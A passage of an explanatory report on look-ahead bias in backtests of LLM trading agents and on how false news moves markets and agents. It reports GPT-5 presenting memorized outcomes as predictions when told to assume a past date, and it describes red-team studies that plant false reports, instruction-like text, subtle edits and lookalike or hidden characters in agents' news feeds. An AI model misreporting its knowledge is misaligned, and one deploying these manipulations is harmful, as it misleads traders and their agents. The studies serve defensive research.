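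Two half-years are a small sample. A Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year has a chance error of about 1.4, and the five agents are not five independent tests because they shared one model, one set of stocks and the same two periods. Market returns were similar in the two periods, but picking stocks may still have been easier in one than in the other.

Li and colleagues found further signs of memory when they removed important events from the agents' inputs or replaced price histories with averages and random paths. Between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same. The agents could have been recalling what happened, but they could also have a tendency to give the same answer whatever they read.

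Other experiments suggest a smaller effect. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each on web text collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. Each model scored headlines from the year after its cutoff, so it could not have learned the outcomes. A score one standard deviation higher predicted a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model of roughly similar size, the difference was 29.5 basis points.

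The best comparison is between versions of the same model. When Yan and colleagues used the 2024 version to score headlines from every year, the effect rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points and the simulated portfolio's Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65. About six-sevenths of the apparent signal therefore remained without later knowledge. They also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which is the extra return that a one-standard-deviation difference between the later and earlier versions' scores predicts. The later version tended to be right when the two disagreed, but this added only 4.7 basis points to the overall effect.

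These date-limited models could still have benefited from leaks in the data. For a stock with a daily standard deviation of 2.5%, an effect of 28.3 basis points implies a correlation of about 0.11, more than five times the 0.02 found in carefully timed tests. Matching headlines to returns that began before the headlines were published would inflate every model's results, including those of models whose training data ended before the outcome.

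Wang's trading agents had memorized much about past stock moves but did not seem to use it. When GPT-5.6 Luna estimated individual stocks' moves over 20-day periods in 2022 without any data, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Yet its forecasts were no better when the prompt included company names. In 43 matched pairs of runs, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 points more, but they also took more market exposure and were no better at picking stocks.

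How much a model's memory inflates its backtest results therefore seems to depend on the task. Scoring thousands of headlines, many from uneventful days, gives a model less chance to use its memory than trading a few famous stocks through a well-known boom. Agents also differ in their prompts, so a developer can't use the percentage from one study to correct another agent's backtest.

### Does hiding names and dates help?

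The easiest remedy is to mask anything that identifies the company or period. In Wang's masked runs, codes replaced tickers, day numbers replaced dates, and prices started at 100. The headlines also left out company names and the names of well-known people and products.

Masking company names can improve returns as well as reduce look-ahead bias. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) compared portfolios that GPT-3.5 chose from original headlines with portfolios it chose from anonymized ones. In the years covered by the model's training, the portfolios based on anonymized headlines earned more. If memory of the outcomes had been the main influence, removing the names should have reduced returns. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge of a company distracted it from the headline, especially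 for large companies. For example, a model that associates a company with success might rate bad news about it too favorably.

Backtests may still have look-ahead bias despite this result, because distraction by company names can hide the gain from remembering what happened. For headlines from after the training period, the difference in results between the original and anonymized versions was no longer statistically significant. An agent that will trade using real names should also be tested with them, since masking names changes how it interprets the news.

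Masking company names and dates doesn't remove what a model already knows, so the model may still work out what was hidden. For example, "A US camera maker receives a $765 million loan to make drug ingredients" identifies Kodak without naming it. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which models reconstructed masked company names and dates from small clues. Masking those clues as well would remove much of the news.

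### Why instructions to ignore the future fail

A developer can instead tell the model to answer as if it were a past date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one question, the model chooses the inflation rate for June 2023 from four possible values. Another version begins "Assume that today is May 31, 2023", and the model has to predict the rate. Each answer also indicates whether the model already knows the outcome or is only predicting it.

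With the instruction, the share of answers in which GPT-5 stated that it already knew the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 described its answers as predictions but still gave the outcomes it had learned.

Asking the model what it knows is also unreliable. On questions where guessing would be right about 27% of the time, GPT-5 was right 76% of the time but said it knew the answer only 38% of the time. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, so a backtest limited to those facts would still include some that the model knew.

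Other tests also suggest that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to ignore their knowledge with models that lacked it, and Jia cites a 52% gap in performance. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model named COVID-19 as a risk when it read companies' earnings calls from 2019. Prompting it to ignore later knowledge did not help.

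### Models without later knowledge

Training a model only on text from before the test period keeps it from memorizing later events, if the text is dated correctly. Yan and colleagues selected web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything from 2016. They also built the models' instruction examples from each year's text, because examples from a modern model could have introduced later facts.

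The date-limited models have 1.3 billion parameters and score about 24% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. They can label a headline, but they are far too weak to run a trading team. Training a modern frontier model on old text would be extremely expensive, and there may not be enough old text. Date-limited models are therefore more useful for estimating how much a model's memory inflates a headline signal than for testing the agent a developer plans to use.

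The same weakness complicates comparisons with ordinary models. Ren and colleagues report Sharpe ratios of 1.53 and 1.76 for two models with no date limit, and 0.95 for ChronoGPT-Instruct, another date-limited model. The lower ratio is 54% to 62% of the higher ones, so at least that share of the apparent predictability was genuine. The true share may be higher, because the smaller model's poorer reading could explain part of the gap.

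Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to suppress later knowledge while a large model writes its answer. They train one small model on text to forget and another on text to keep. For each possible next word, they adjust the large model's score:

adjusted score = large model + α × (keep model − forget model).

The method makes a word less likely if only the "forget" model scores it highly, and α sets how strongly. With this correction, Gemma 3, an open Google model, recalled far fewer memorized mergers and lost almost nothing on a general exam. But the method requires access to the model's internal word scores and a good sample of what to forget. It can also go wrong when the small models are set up for a different answer format. Merchant and Levy did not test it in a trading backtest, so its effect on an agent's measured returns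 is unknown.

### Testing after the cutoff

A model cannot remember events from after its training, so the clearest backtest uses only later news. The difficulty is to establish where its knowledge ends. Jia estimated each model's effective cutoff as the last month for which it still committed to an answer about the market in more than 10% of repeated queries. The cutoffs of 12 models ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven had an official date to compare:

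| Measured cutoff compared with the developer's date | Models |
|---|---|
| Three to eight months earlier | 5 |
| The same month | 1 |
| One month later | 1 |

A test can be contaminated if a model's knowledge cutoff is later than expected. DeepSeek publishes no cutoff date, and Jia measured knowledge up to July 2025, later than circulating estimates. A measured cutoff earlier than the official one does not itself contaminate a test that begins after the official date. It may only mean that the test could have started a few months earlier. Using the same test period for several models is also risky, because one model's training data may cover months that another's does not.

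The measured end of a model's knowledge depends on what the test asks. Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B kept giving definite answers about stock moves until its official cutoff in December 2023. In FinDendro, the same model's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. A model can keep giving definite answers after they stop being accurate, and it may recall a dramatic share-price move better than a monthly statistic. Starting the test at the model's public release is safer than relying on any of these estimates, provided the tester records the exact version, because the provider may later update a model under the same name with newer training data. The tester must also turn off web search, which some model services enable by default.

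Post-release tests are short. A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of trading has a standard error of about 1, and the year may not include a crash. Developers who switch to a newly released model also have to start the test period again. Testing after release doesn't correct wrongly dated news, so it still requires an archive with accurate publication dates.

Live trading, even with simulated money, removes both sources of look-ahead bias because later news and prices do not exist yet. But a developer cannot rerun a live trading day with a different prompt, and a model released next year cannot trade the same days as today's models. Even without look-ahead bias, a short live contest can fail to distinguish skill from luck.

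### How to store and time-stamp news

A backtest needs point-in-time data, records stored so that a query for a past moment returns only what was available then. For news, this means keeping every version of an article with its publication time, the time the agent's feed first received it, and the time of its last update. Suppose Larkfield corrects its release in the afternoon:

| Version | Published or updated | First seen | Text |
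|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 10:04 | Larkfield recalls 40,000 vans |
| 2 | 13:00 | 13:04 | Larkfield recalls 60,000 vans |

A query "as of" a given time returns the latest version of a story first seen by then. Suppose a story reports a recall of 40,000 vans and is later corrected to 60,000. A query as of 10:02 returns nothing, one as of 10:05 returns 40,000, and one as of 14:00 returns 60,000. If an archive overwrites the text but keeps the original publication time, an agent would see the corrected figure three hours early. If it keeps only the update time, the recall is missing from the morning's data and looks new in the afternoon. Company accounts and economic statistics need the same treatment, because companies and agencies revise them.

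Developers have first-seen times only for news they collected live. For a purchased archive, they have to estimate when each item would have arrived by adding a realistic delay to its publication time.

Crawl time, when a crawler first observed an article, is a common but imperfect substitute for publication time. Mohanty (2026), in *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, used headlines from GDELT, a public database that monitors news sites, and grouped them by the time GDELT had observed them. An article published at 15:50 and observed at 16:10 would fall into the next trading day's group. This delay can make news look less useful than it was, or make an old page look new, but it does not give the model later information. Mohanty's archive also did not track updated stories as versions of one article. The model saw exact dates, so it could have recalled later events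 from its training data even if every publication time had been correct.

Developers can check a news vendor's timestamps against the times when the SEC accepted the related company filings. Wang's benchmark stores these acceptance times with its 2026 news. A company may send a press release to a newswire before it files with the SEC, so a single news item timestamped before the filing doesn't prove an error. But if many items precede their filings by almost exactly four or five hours, the vendor has probably confused New York time with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

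When the timing of a news item is unclear, Wang also assumes the later time. An item with only a date becomes available at the end of that day, and an item stamped exactly at the market close counts from the next trading day. These rules would have prevented the false profit in the Larkfield example. They can also delay news that a real agent would have had sooner, so the test may understate what the agent could earn.

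### Can anyone prove that a backtest is clean?

Wang's benchmark checks for leaks of future information by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then replaying the agent's recorded answers. If anything the agent would have seen up to that day changes, later data has leaked into its inputs. To test the check, Wang planted 48 leaks, including calendar-date matching and a four-hour time-zone error. The original version caught 36. It missed 12 short leaks because it changed the data on days when the agent made no decision. When Wang moved the changes to decision days, the check caught all 48 and raised no false alarms.

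A check of this kind can find a leak but can't prove that none exists, because it tries only some dates and some alternative futures. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, defines the property that a proof would need to establish. Let D and D′ be any two sets of data that agree on everything available by time t. A system is free of look-ahead if, for every such pair and every decision time t,

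decision at t using D = decision at t using D′.

No change to later data may alter an earlier decision. This requirement comes from computer security, where "non-interference" means that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs. A trading test treats later data as the secret input.

Fonseca separates the time a value describes from the time it becomes available. Larkfield, for example, may publish its March sales in May. The checker gives each value an upper bound on its availability time, and the result of a calculation takes the latest bound among its inputs. If a program combines the 10:04 headline with that day's closing price, the result has a bound of 16:00. The checker rejects its use in a 10:05 decision, even if the program relabels it as 09:30. A query as of 10:05 passes because it can return only data available by then.

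No checker can determine whether every possible program leaks future information. If the time a value becomes available can depend on an arbitrary calculation, detecting leaks would require solving the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. In most backtests, however, the data source's schedule fixes when each value becomes available. For these, Fonseca proves that any program the checker accepts is free of look-ahead, and the checking time grows in proportion to the program's length. In a test with 33 planted leaks, the checker missed none, while a detector that compared pairs of runs missed 18. The checker does raise some false alarms, because it cannot always determine whether a late input affects a calculation's result.

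The proof assumes that the source's times are correct. If a vendor stamps the Larkfield recall 09:00 instead of 10:00, the checker will accept a trade at the opening price. The proof also covers only the data that pass through the program, not what a language model learned in training. A backtest could pass the check and still show the Kodak headline to a model that has memorized the next day's price.

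## What have false reports done to real markets?

Even with perfect timestamps, a backtest treats every news item as true. Real feeds sometimes carry false reports, and in the best-known cases prices moved by 1% to nearly 60% within minutes. An old story about United Airlines spread by accident in 2008, but other false reports were deliberate.

### A fake press release: Emulex, 2000

In August 2000, Mark Jakob was losing money on a bet against Emulex, a maker of computer-networking parts. Jakob, a 23-year-old former employee of the press-release distributor Internet Wire, had sold 3,000 shares short at about $80, and the price had since risen above $113. The SEC's complaint (2000) describes what happened next.

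On the evening of 24 August, Jakob emailed Internet Wire a press release under an alias, posing as a representative of Emulex. The release falsely claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that the chief executive had resigned, and that the company would restate a profit as a loss. Internet Wire issued it at 09:30 the next morning, and at 10:13 a news service repeated the claims in a headline. Over the next 16 minutes, investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell 59%, from $103.94 to $43.00, according to the SEC (2001). Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false. Trading resumed later that day, and the shares closed at $105.75.

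Jakob closed his short position at a profit as Emulex shares fell, then bought 3,500 shares and sold them after the weekend. He made about $241,000 from the scheme and was sentenced to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

The steep fall began 43 minutes after the release became public. Traders sold heavily only when a news service repeated the release without confirming it. Neither of the SEC's accounts of the fall mentions automated trading, and people could have done all the selling in 16 minutes.

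### A hijacked news account: the Associated Press, 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a major news agency, and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The post went out at 13:07:50 (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, in two minutes (Dawn, *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*). Oil also fell, and gold and US government bonds rose.

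Reuters estimated that the drop wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500's value, KQED reported. Wang and Saxena say the loss came within three minutes of the post. The AP quickly announced that hackers had taken over its account, and the Dow had fully recovered by 13:18.

An agent that checks its feeds every few minutes could have found the post at 13:10, sold near the low, and bought back at the original price after the denial. It would have lost about 1%, roughly 30 times the 3 basis points that a fairly positive news score predicts for a typical trade.

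Experts disagreed about whether trading programs had reacted to the tweet itself. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, found that high-frequency trading firms first reacted 15 seconds after it appeared. Most of their programs respond to data within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought that people had sold first and programs had followed the falling price. Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading, thought programs might have sold because of the tweet. Even a simple word-counting program would almost certainly have detected a post that combined "explosions", "Obama" and "White House".

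Public trading data cannot settle the question, because an order record shows the time, price and size of a trade but not what the trader or program had read. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* similarly says that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make it difficult to establish cause and effect, so it relies on published commentary about the crash. A program with no access to Twitter could also have sold because of the tweet, by reacting to other traders' sales.

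### An unsourced headline: the tariff pause, 2025

On 7 April 2025, US share prices were falling because of new tariffs. At about 08:30, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether the government would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said only that the president would decide. By 10:11, his answer had turned into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

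The timelines in CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) and Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied amid false* (2025) show how little each outlet had to go on:

| Time | Who carried the claim | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with roughly 1,000 followers | A headline from "trading desks", by its own account |
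| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News | Another X post and the rising market |
| 10:15 | CNBC presenters, on air | A headline whose source they were still looking for |
| 10:19 | Reuters | CNBC |

CNBC also showed the claim in an on-screen banner because an employee wrongly believed someone had confirmed it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

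On the day a false headline announced a tariff pause, the Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then back to a loss of 629, as Jones (2025) reports in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock*. The value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to figures in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025). A CNBC reporter relayed the White House's denial at 10:33, but Reuters did not formally withdraw its alert until 12:28.

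Prices began to climb at 10:09, before the first X post, so that post cannot have started the rally. Traders may already have been passing the headline around privately, as Hammer Capital said, but nobody has publicly traced its origin. The people behind Walter Bloomberg told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving, and their post then gave others a reason to buy. An LLM trading agent that receives headlines and prices in one prompt could also treat a price rise as evidence that a headline is true.

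Checking for a second source would not have helped much either. By 10:19, an agent could have found the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters, but none of them had confirmed it. An agent that waited for the Reuters alert would also have bought after most of the rise. ForexLive, a market-news site, gave a better clue at 10:14, when it warned that the source was unclear.

On 9 April, Trump announced a real 90-day pause on some tariffs for all countries except China. An agent that had bought on the false headline and kept the shares may well have made money, so its profits alone would not have revealed the mistake.

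### Have LLM agents traded on a false report?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an LLM agent trading with real money on a false report. Wang and Saxena consider the danger urgent and open their study with the false AP tweet of 2013.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that agents are safe. The brokers' agent products are less than a year old, and a customer who lost a few hundred dollars on a false headline might never discover why. The well-known cases drew attention because they moved a whole market or more than halved a share price. Reporters and regulators would rarely notice a false item that cost a few small accounts money.

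An LLM agent's mistake should in principle be easier to investigate than the 2013 crash, because the agent's prompt contains the text it read. But investigators can check that text only if someone has saved the prompts, including those from earlier days if the agent stores beliefs.

### Which companies do false articles target?

Most false articles concern a single company and don't cause a market-wide shock. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*, accounting researcher Austin Moss says their writers "choose firms that are hard to understand". In 2018, for example, a pseudonymous contributor to Seeking Alpha alleged that Farmland Partners, a real-estate company, might have invented its earnings. The company's shares fell by more than 40% in a day, and the people behind the article profited because they had bet against the stock. Farmland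 Partners won its lawsuit after three years.

*The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) examined 125,475 Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018. A language-analysis method labelled 2.5% of them as fake. Articles were less likely to be labelled fake when the company was more transparent, as measured by how often its managers issued forecasts and how readable its annual report was. The likelihood was 8% lower when the number of forecasts was one standard deviation higher, and 10% lower when readability was one standard deviation higher. These are relative changes, so an 8% reduction takes a 2.5% chance down to 2.3%. For small companies and those that few analysts followed, the number of forecasts made no significant difference, but readability still did.

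Fake articles were most common the day before a company announced its earnings and fell back to their usual level within two days of the announcement. Other articles peaked the day after the announcement and stayed common for eight days. Liu and Moss infer that dishonest writers want the attention around earnings but avoid publishing once investors can check their claims against real figures. If so, an agent should be most suspicious of contributor articles just before earnings.

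### How reliable are the "fake" labels?

These findings depend on a labelling method that Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) developed in *Fake News* using a rare collection of known fakes. A publicity firm had offered Rick Pearson, a Seeking Alpha contributor, money to promote shares with false information. He went undercover and passed the evidence to the SEC. His evidence and the SEC's investigation together yielded 171 articles about 47 companies, by 20 writers who had concealed that they were paid. Kogan and colleagues compared these with 334 ordinary articles by the same writers.

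The method uses a program that scores writing style. Research on deception suggests that liars use "I" less, write shorter sentences, and use more words such as "could". Among the known articles, the method labelled 18 as fake, 17 of them correctly, but it missed the other 154 fakes.

The method's "fake" labels would be less reliable across Seeking Alpha than in the test, where 17 of 18 were correct, because a third of the test articles were fake. Kogan and colleagues estimate that about 2.8% of all Seeking Alpha articles are fake, or 280 in every 10,000. At the test's error rates, the method would correctly flag 28 of those 280 and wrongly flag 29 of the 9,720 genuine articles, so about half of its "fake" labels would be wrong. Kogan and colleagues similarly estimate that the articles they labelled fake had an average 45% probability of being fake.

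Liu and Moss used the same approach, so many of their "fake" articles may be honest. These mistakes may be more common just before earnings, when articles naturally speculate about what the results "could" be, because the program counts that wording as a sign of deception. Some of the peak in "fake" articles before earnings may therefore reflect writing style.

### What paid articles did to prices

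The results for the known fakes do not depend on these labels. In the three days after a fake article was published, trading volume rose over 50% more than after the same writers' ordinary articles, and the stock's own volatility was about 40% higher. One article in September 2013 promoted a drug-delivery technology that the company Biozone had stopped developing the year before, according to the SEC. Daily trading in Biozone rose from about 1,100 shares to more than 4.5 million within two days.

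Prices moved much more slowly than in the Emulex and AP cases. Shares of companies that would rank in the bottom tenth of the New York Stock Exchange by size rose by an average of 8% over six months, lost the whole gain over the course of a year, and ended 2.5% below where they started. Someone who bought at the six-month mark would have lost about 10%. An agent that checked for a denial after an hour, or even a month, would usually have found none. In the wider set of articles that only the program had labelled fake, the effect on the smallest companies was much weaker, and large companies' prices did not respond.

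The 8% is probably larger than the effect of a typical fake article, because the SEC is more likely to pursue schemes that had a large effect. The sample leaves out articles that nobody acted on and frauds that nobody discovered. The articles were also not the only influence on prices, since small companies often issued press releases and regulatory filings around the same time, apparently as part of the same campaign. Galena Biopharma's share price rose from about $2 to over $7 in 2013 and early 2014, while writers the company had paid through publicity firms published at least a dozen favourable articles. Checking such an article against Galena's own announcements would not have given an agent independent confirmation, because Galena had paid for the article.

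Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News* reports that more than 250 articles in the SEC's cases included a false disclosure that the company had not paid the writer. Some of the articles appeared on Benzinga, whose newswire supplied the news items for Feng and colleagues' trading system.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, a second study of the SEC's cases, found that fake articles attracted more attention than legitimate ones but led to smaller increases in trading volume and smaller price moves. It concludes that the market appears to price fake news correctly. The two studies used different comparison articles, which may explain why they disagree about trading volume. The average price reaction could also be smaller even if fake articles caused large pricing errors in the smallest companies, where Kogan and colleagues found the clearest effect.

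Exposing the fraud affected honest articles too. After the SEC's investigation became public in 2014, trading in response to all articles on the platforms fell by 5.2%, with no comparable drop for stories in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. The published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), reports a 23.5% fall for small companies. Readers also began to write "fake" and "fraud" more often in their comments, but no more often under fake articles than under genuine ones.

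## How often does a false item change an agent's trade?

Trading records don't show what an agent would have done without a false report, so researchers run an agent on genuine text, run it again with a planted item (a false or altered text meant to change its decision), and compare the results. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the decision changes. In the main experiments it ranges from about 20% to 62%, and two false reports changed the agent's decision on every stock in the test. Much of this range comes from how researchers set up the experiments and what they counted as a success.

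### False news and false instructions

Wang and Saxena ran the largest of these experiments, with about 10,000 decisions. They assumed a weak attacker who can post on public channels but cannot see the agent's prompt, does not know which model it uses, cannot take over a news agency's account and has no money to trade with. They tested the attack on their own simple one-call agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini and follows price trends, using 15 US stocks, including Apple, Exxon Mobil and Lumentum, a maker of optical parts.

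For the main comparison, the researchers wrote 25 false items, five of each of five kinds. The agent read each item ten times for each stock, for a total of 3,750 runs. In another 3,000 runs, it read 20 texts that posed as instructions, for example by claiming authority over the agent. A run counted as a success if the agent changed its action or the number of shares it traded.

| Kind of text | Decisions changed |
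|---|---|
| A single false fact | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A claimed change of mood, without facts | 51% |
| **All false news** | **62%** |
| **Text posing as instructions** | **14%** |

According to Wang and Saxena, the gap probably arises because the agent's prompt gives it a fixed goal, which a stray instruction contradicts. The prompt also requires the agent to treat news as evidence, so acting on false news breaks none of its rules. A quarter of the instructions targeted tools that this agent did not have. The rate for the rest is 16%.

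The 62% is less precise than it would be with 3,750 independent runs. All the runs used market data from the same day, and the ten repetitions of each item are not independent because the model's settings let its answers vary very little. If each stock counts as one observation, the 95% interval is about 52% to 72%, still far above 14%. Rates ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon.

Two of the 25 items changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One reported a chief executive's arrest and the other a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue. Picking the best two of 25 after seeing the results usually overstates their effect, but both also changed the decision in all 600 runs of a later repeat.

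Another 990 runs used 22 items about specific events. False reports about regulators changed 67% of decisions, reports about executives, insiders and short sellers changed 64%, and earnings and analyst news changed 46%. Vague talk about a stock's prospects changed only 26%. These items may have had much more effect than everyday bad news because their claims were more dramatic. Everyday bad news did not make the agents in Wang's portfolio tests any more likely to sell.

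### What the agent was about to do

Without false news, the agent would have bought five of the 15 stocks that day and done nothing with the other ten. Its plan strongly affected which false items succeeded:

| Kind of false item | Agent planned to do nothing | Agent planned to buy |
|---|---|---|
| A single false fact | 69% | 100% |
| Invented technical indicators | 91% | 12% |
| All five kinds | 68% | 48% |

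Wang and Saxena suggest that invented indicators can give an agent a reason to trade where it had none, but cannot overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. A simpler explanation for the 12% is that the invented indicators, which they describe as favourable to the stock, gave an agent that already planned to buy no reason to change its mind. Even if the agent believed the item completely, the attack would have counted as a failure.

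The same problem affects bad news. Suppose an agent owns no shares in Larkfield Motors and plans to do nothing, then reads a false post about a recall. Even if it believes the post, it will still do nothing, so the researchers record no change. If it had planned to buy 50 shares and the post made it cancel, they would record a change. This probably explains much of why false reports of good earnings changed 71% of decisions while false reports of bad earnings changed 22%.

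In another test, the success rate was 0%, but the agent already owned the stock and had planned to sell it, so bad news could not change its action. The result therefore does not show that agents are safe when they already own the stock.

The rate also depended on the trading style set in the prompt. On five stocks, false items changed 70% of decisions when the prompt told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when it told the agent to trade only with high confidence. The cautious prompt brought the rate to zero for the three stocks the agent had planned to leave alone. For the two it had planned to buy, the rate was still 70%, no lower than under a prompt between the cautious and aggressive ones.

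### How one claim scored both 100% and 0%

To test which features of a false item matter, Wang and Saxena changed the wording of five items one feature at a time. The original report of a chief executive's arrest changed the decision in every run. That rate fell to 0% when they removed the source it named, and also when they kept the source but removed the words that made the report sound urgent. Presenting a report as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, while its length made little difference.

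They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility instead of evidence. Real breaking news has the same signs, which is one reason text-only filters struggle to distinguish it from false items.

This finding rests on a small test in which each item appeared with only one stock and each version ran five times. The deleted wording also mentioned investigators and a halt in trading, either of which would be a reason to sell, so removing it weakened the claim as well as its sourcing.

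*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) appears to contradict this. Lu and Zhang tested programs that read news and estimate the probability of an event, such as a company's insolvency. They put different publishers' names on the same false articles: major newswires, obscure websites, or the outlets that appeared most often in the collection. The articles raised the average estimated probability by about 0.21 in all three cases.

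The two results are compatible because Wang and Saxena removed a source that the story cited, while Lu and Zhang swapped one publisher's label for another. A model could respond to an official quoted in a story but not to who published it. A quote from an official would be a poor basis for trust, since anyone can attribute a false claim to an official.

The trading agent did usefully check whether an item named the company it was considering. False items about other companies changed only 7% of its decisions. Most of those changes involved closely related companies, such as another large technology company when the agent was considering Nvidia.

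### What the changed trades did to the account

A trade changed by false news doesn't necessarily lose money. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of daily trading in six stocks, with accounts that started with $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. On average, accounts ended $30 higher after a single false item of good news, and $125 higher after a single false item of bad news, than they would have without it. The one trade that the false item caused affected the final balance less than ordinary price movements over the following weeks.

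Planting a false item every day had a larger effect. Repeated good news led the agent to take positions worth $16,000 to $17,000, about 80% of what it could afford. Repeated bad news made it sell or stay out of the market. The attacker therefore controlled the direction of the trades, but the market determined whether they made money:

| False news planted every day | Average change in final balance | Range across the six stocks | Change in largest fall from a peak |
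|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | +$1,309 | −$698 to +$4,904 | 7.9 points larger |
| Bad news | −$309 | −$799 to +$353 | 4.1 points smaller |

Victims of the false good news mostly made money, because most of these stocks rose. Much of the average gain came from Micron, a maker of memory chips, and without it the average is $590. The accounts also carried far more risk than their owners had chosen. In a falling market, the same false items would have caused losses.

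To profit from the forced trades, the attacker also needs capital and a brokerage account to trade ahead of the victims or against them. One agent trading a small account would barely move a large company's share price, so the attacker would need many agents to react to the same post.

### Small edits to genuine news

An attacker can also alter a true story slightly, by changing a figure, a date or the cause of an event. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes a program that makes such edits and rewrites the result in a journalistic or academic style. The program keeps only versions that closely resemble the original and are hard to detect. It then records which kinds of edit changed the agent's decisions and uses those more often.

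One test used an agent with a memory like FinMem's that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. The agent's decisions with and without false news differed on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). With so few days, the 95% interval is roughly 15 to 38%.

This attacker has much more access than someone who can only post. It edits news and also changes the agent's standing instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence or fear of loss. When the instructions were left unchanged, decisions changed on 14 days instead of 16. The edited news therefore seems to have caused most of the changes, although a difference of two days is too small to measure the effect of the instructions.

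Liu and colleagues also report a "misinformation exposure rate" of 69%, meaning that 69% of the text the agent retrieved was planted. This is not a success rate, because agents that read more false text did not necessarily change more decisions. A rival method reached an exposure rate of 73% but changed decisions on only 15% of days.

Some of the 16 days counted may result from an earlier changed trade rather than a new false item. A changed trade alters what the agent owns and remembers, so its later decisions can differ even if it ignores every later false item.

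The effect on returns was inconsistent. The full attack lowered the agent's gain only slightly, from 23.50% without false news to 22.27%. Three rival attacks changed between 9 and 13 decisions, yet the agent's return under them rose to between 39.86% and 52.73%.

### Headlines with invisible changes

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways that a person reading the feed would not see, unlike the items discussed so far. In one version, they replaced letters in a company's name with near-identical letters from another alphabet, so the program no longer matched the headline to the company. In the other, they added negative words that a web page hides from readers but a program may still process.

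The target system used the older arrangement, in which FinBERT scored sentiment and ordinary code chose the trades. The code averaged the scores over seven days and combined them with a price forecast to trade ten large US stocks. Starting with $1 million, the system gained 19.22% over the 14 months from February 2024 to April 2025.

Rizvani and colleagues simulated an attacker who could alter one stock's headlines on one day. Such an attacker would need control over what an outlet publishes or over its connection to the trading system, which is harder to obtain than a social-media account. The researchers repeated the simulation for every available combination of stock and day, about 8,000 trials.

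| | Lookalike letters | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99% not matched to the company | 66% changed from positive to negative or the reverse |
| Average effect on the 14-month return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Largest loss | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The 17.7-point cut in returns is the worst case among thousands of trials and applies to the whole 14 months, although the paper's summary describes it as a cut in annual returns. It came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia's headlines with lookalike letters the next day raised the return by 4.58 points.

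Even the average loss is surprisingly large. Without any news, the system gained 7.9%, so all the headlines about ten companies over 14 months added about 11 percentage points. Losing one company's headlines for one day removed about a third of that gain on average, which is more than the missing information can have been worth. Rizvani and colleagues attribute the loss to knock-on effects, in which one changed trade alters how the system divides its money afterwards.

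But knock-on effects can help as well as hurt, so they don't explain why the average trial lost money. The original run may have been lucky, in which case almost any disturbance would tend to lower its return. Repeating the simulation with a harmless random change to one day's trades would show how much of the 3 to 4 points comes from the false information itself.

### A month of false news and posts

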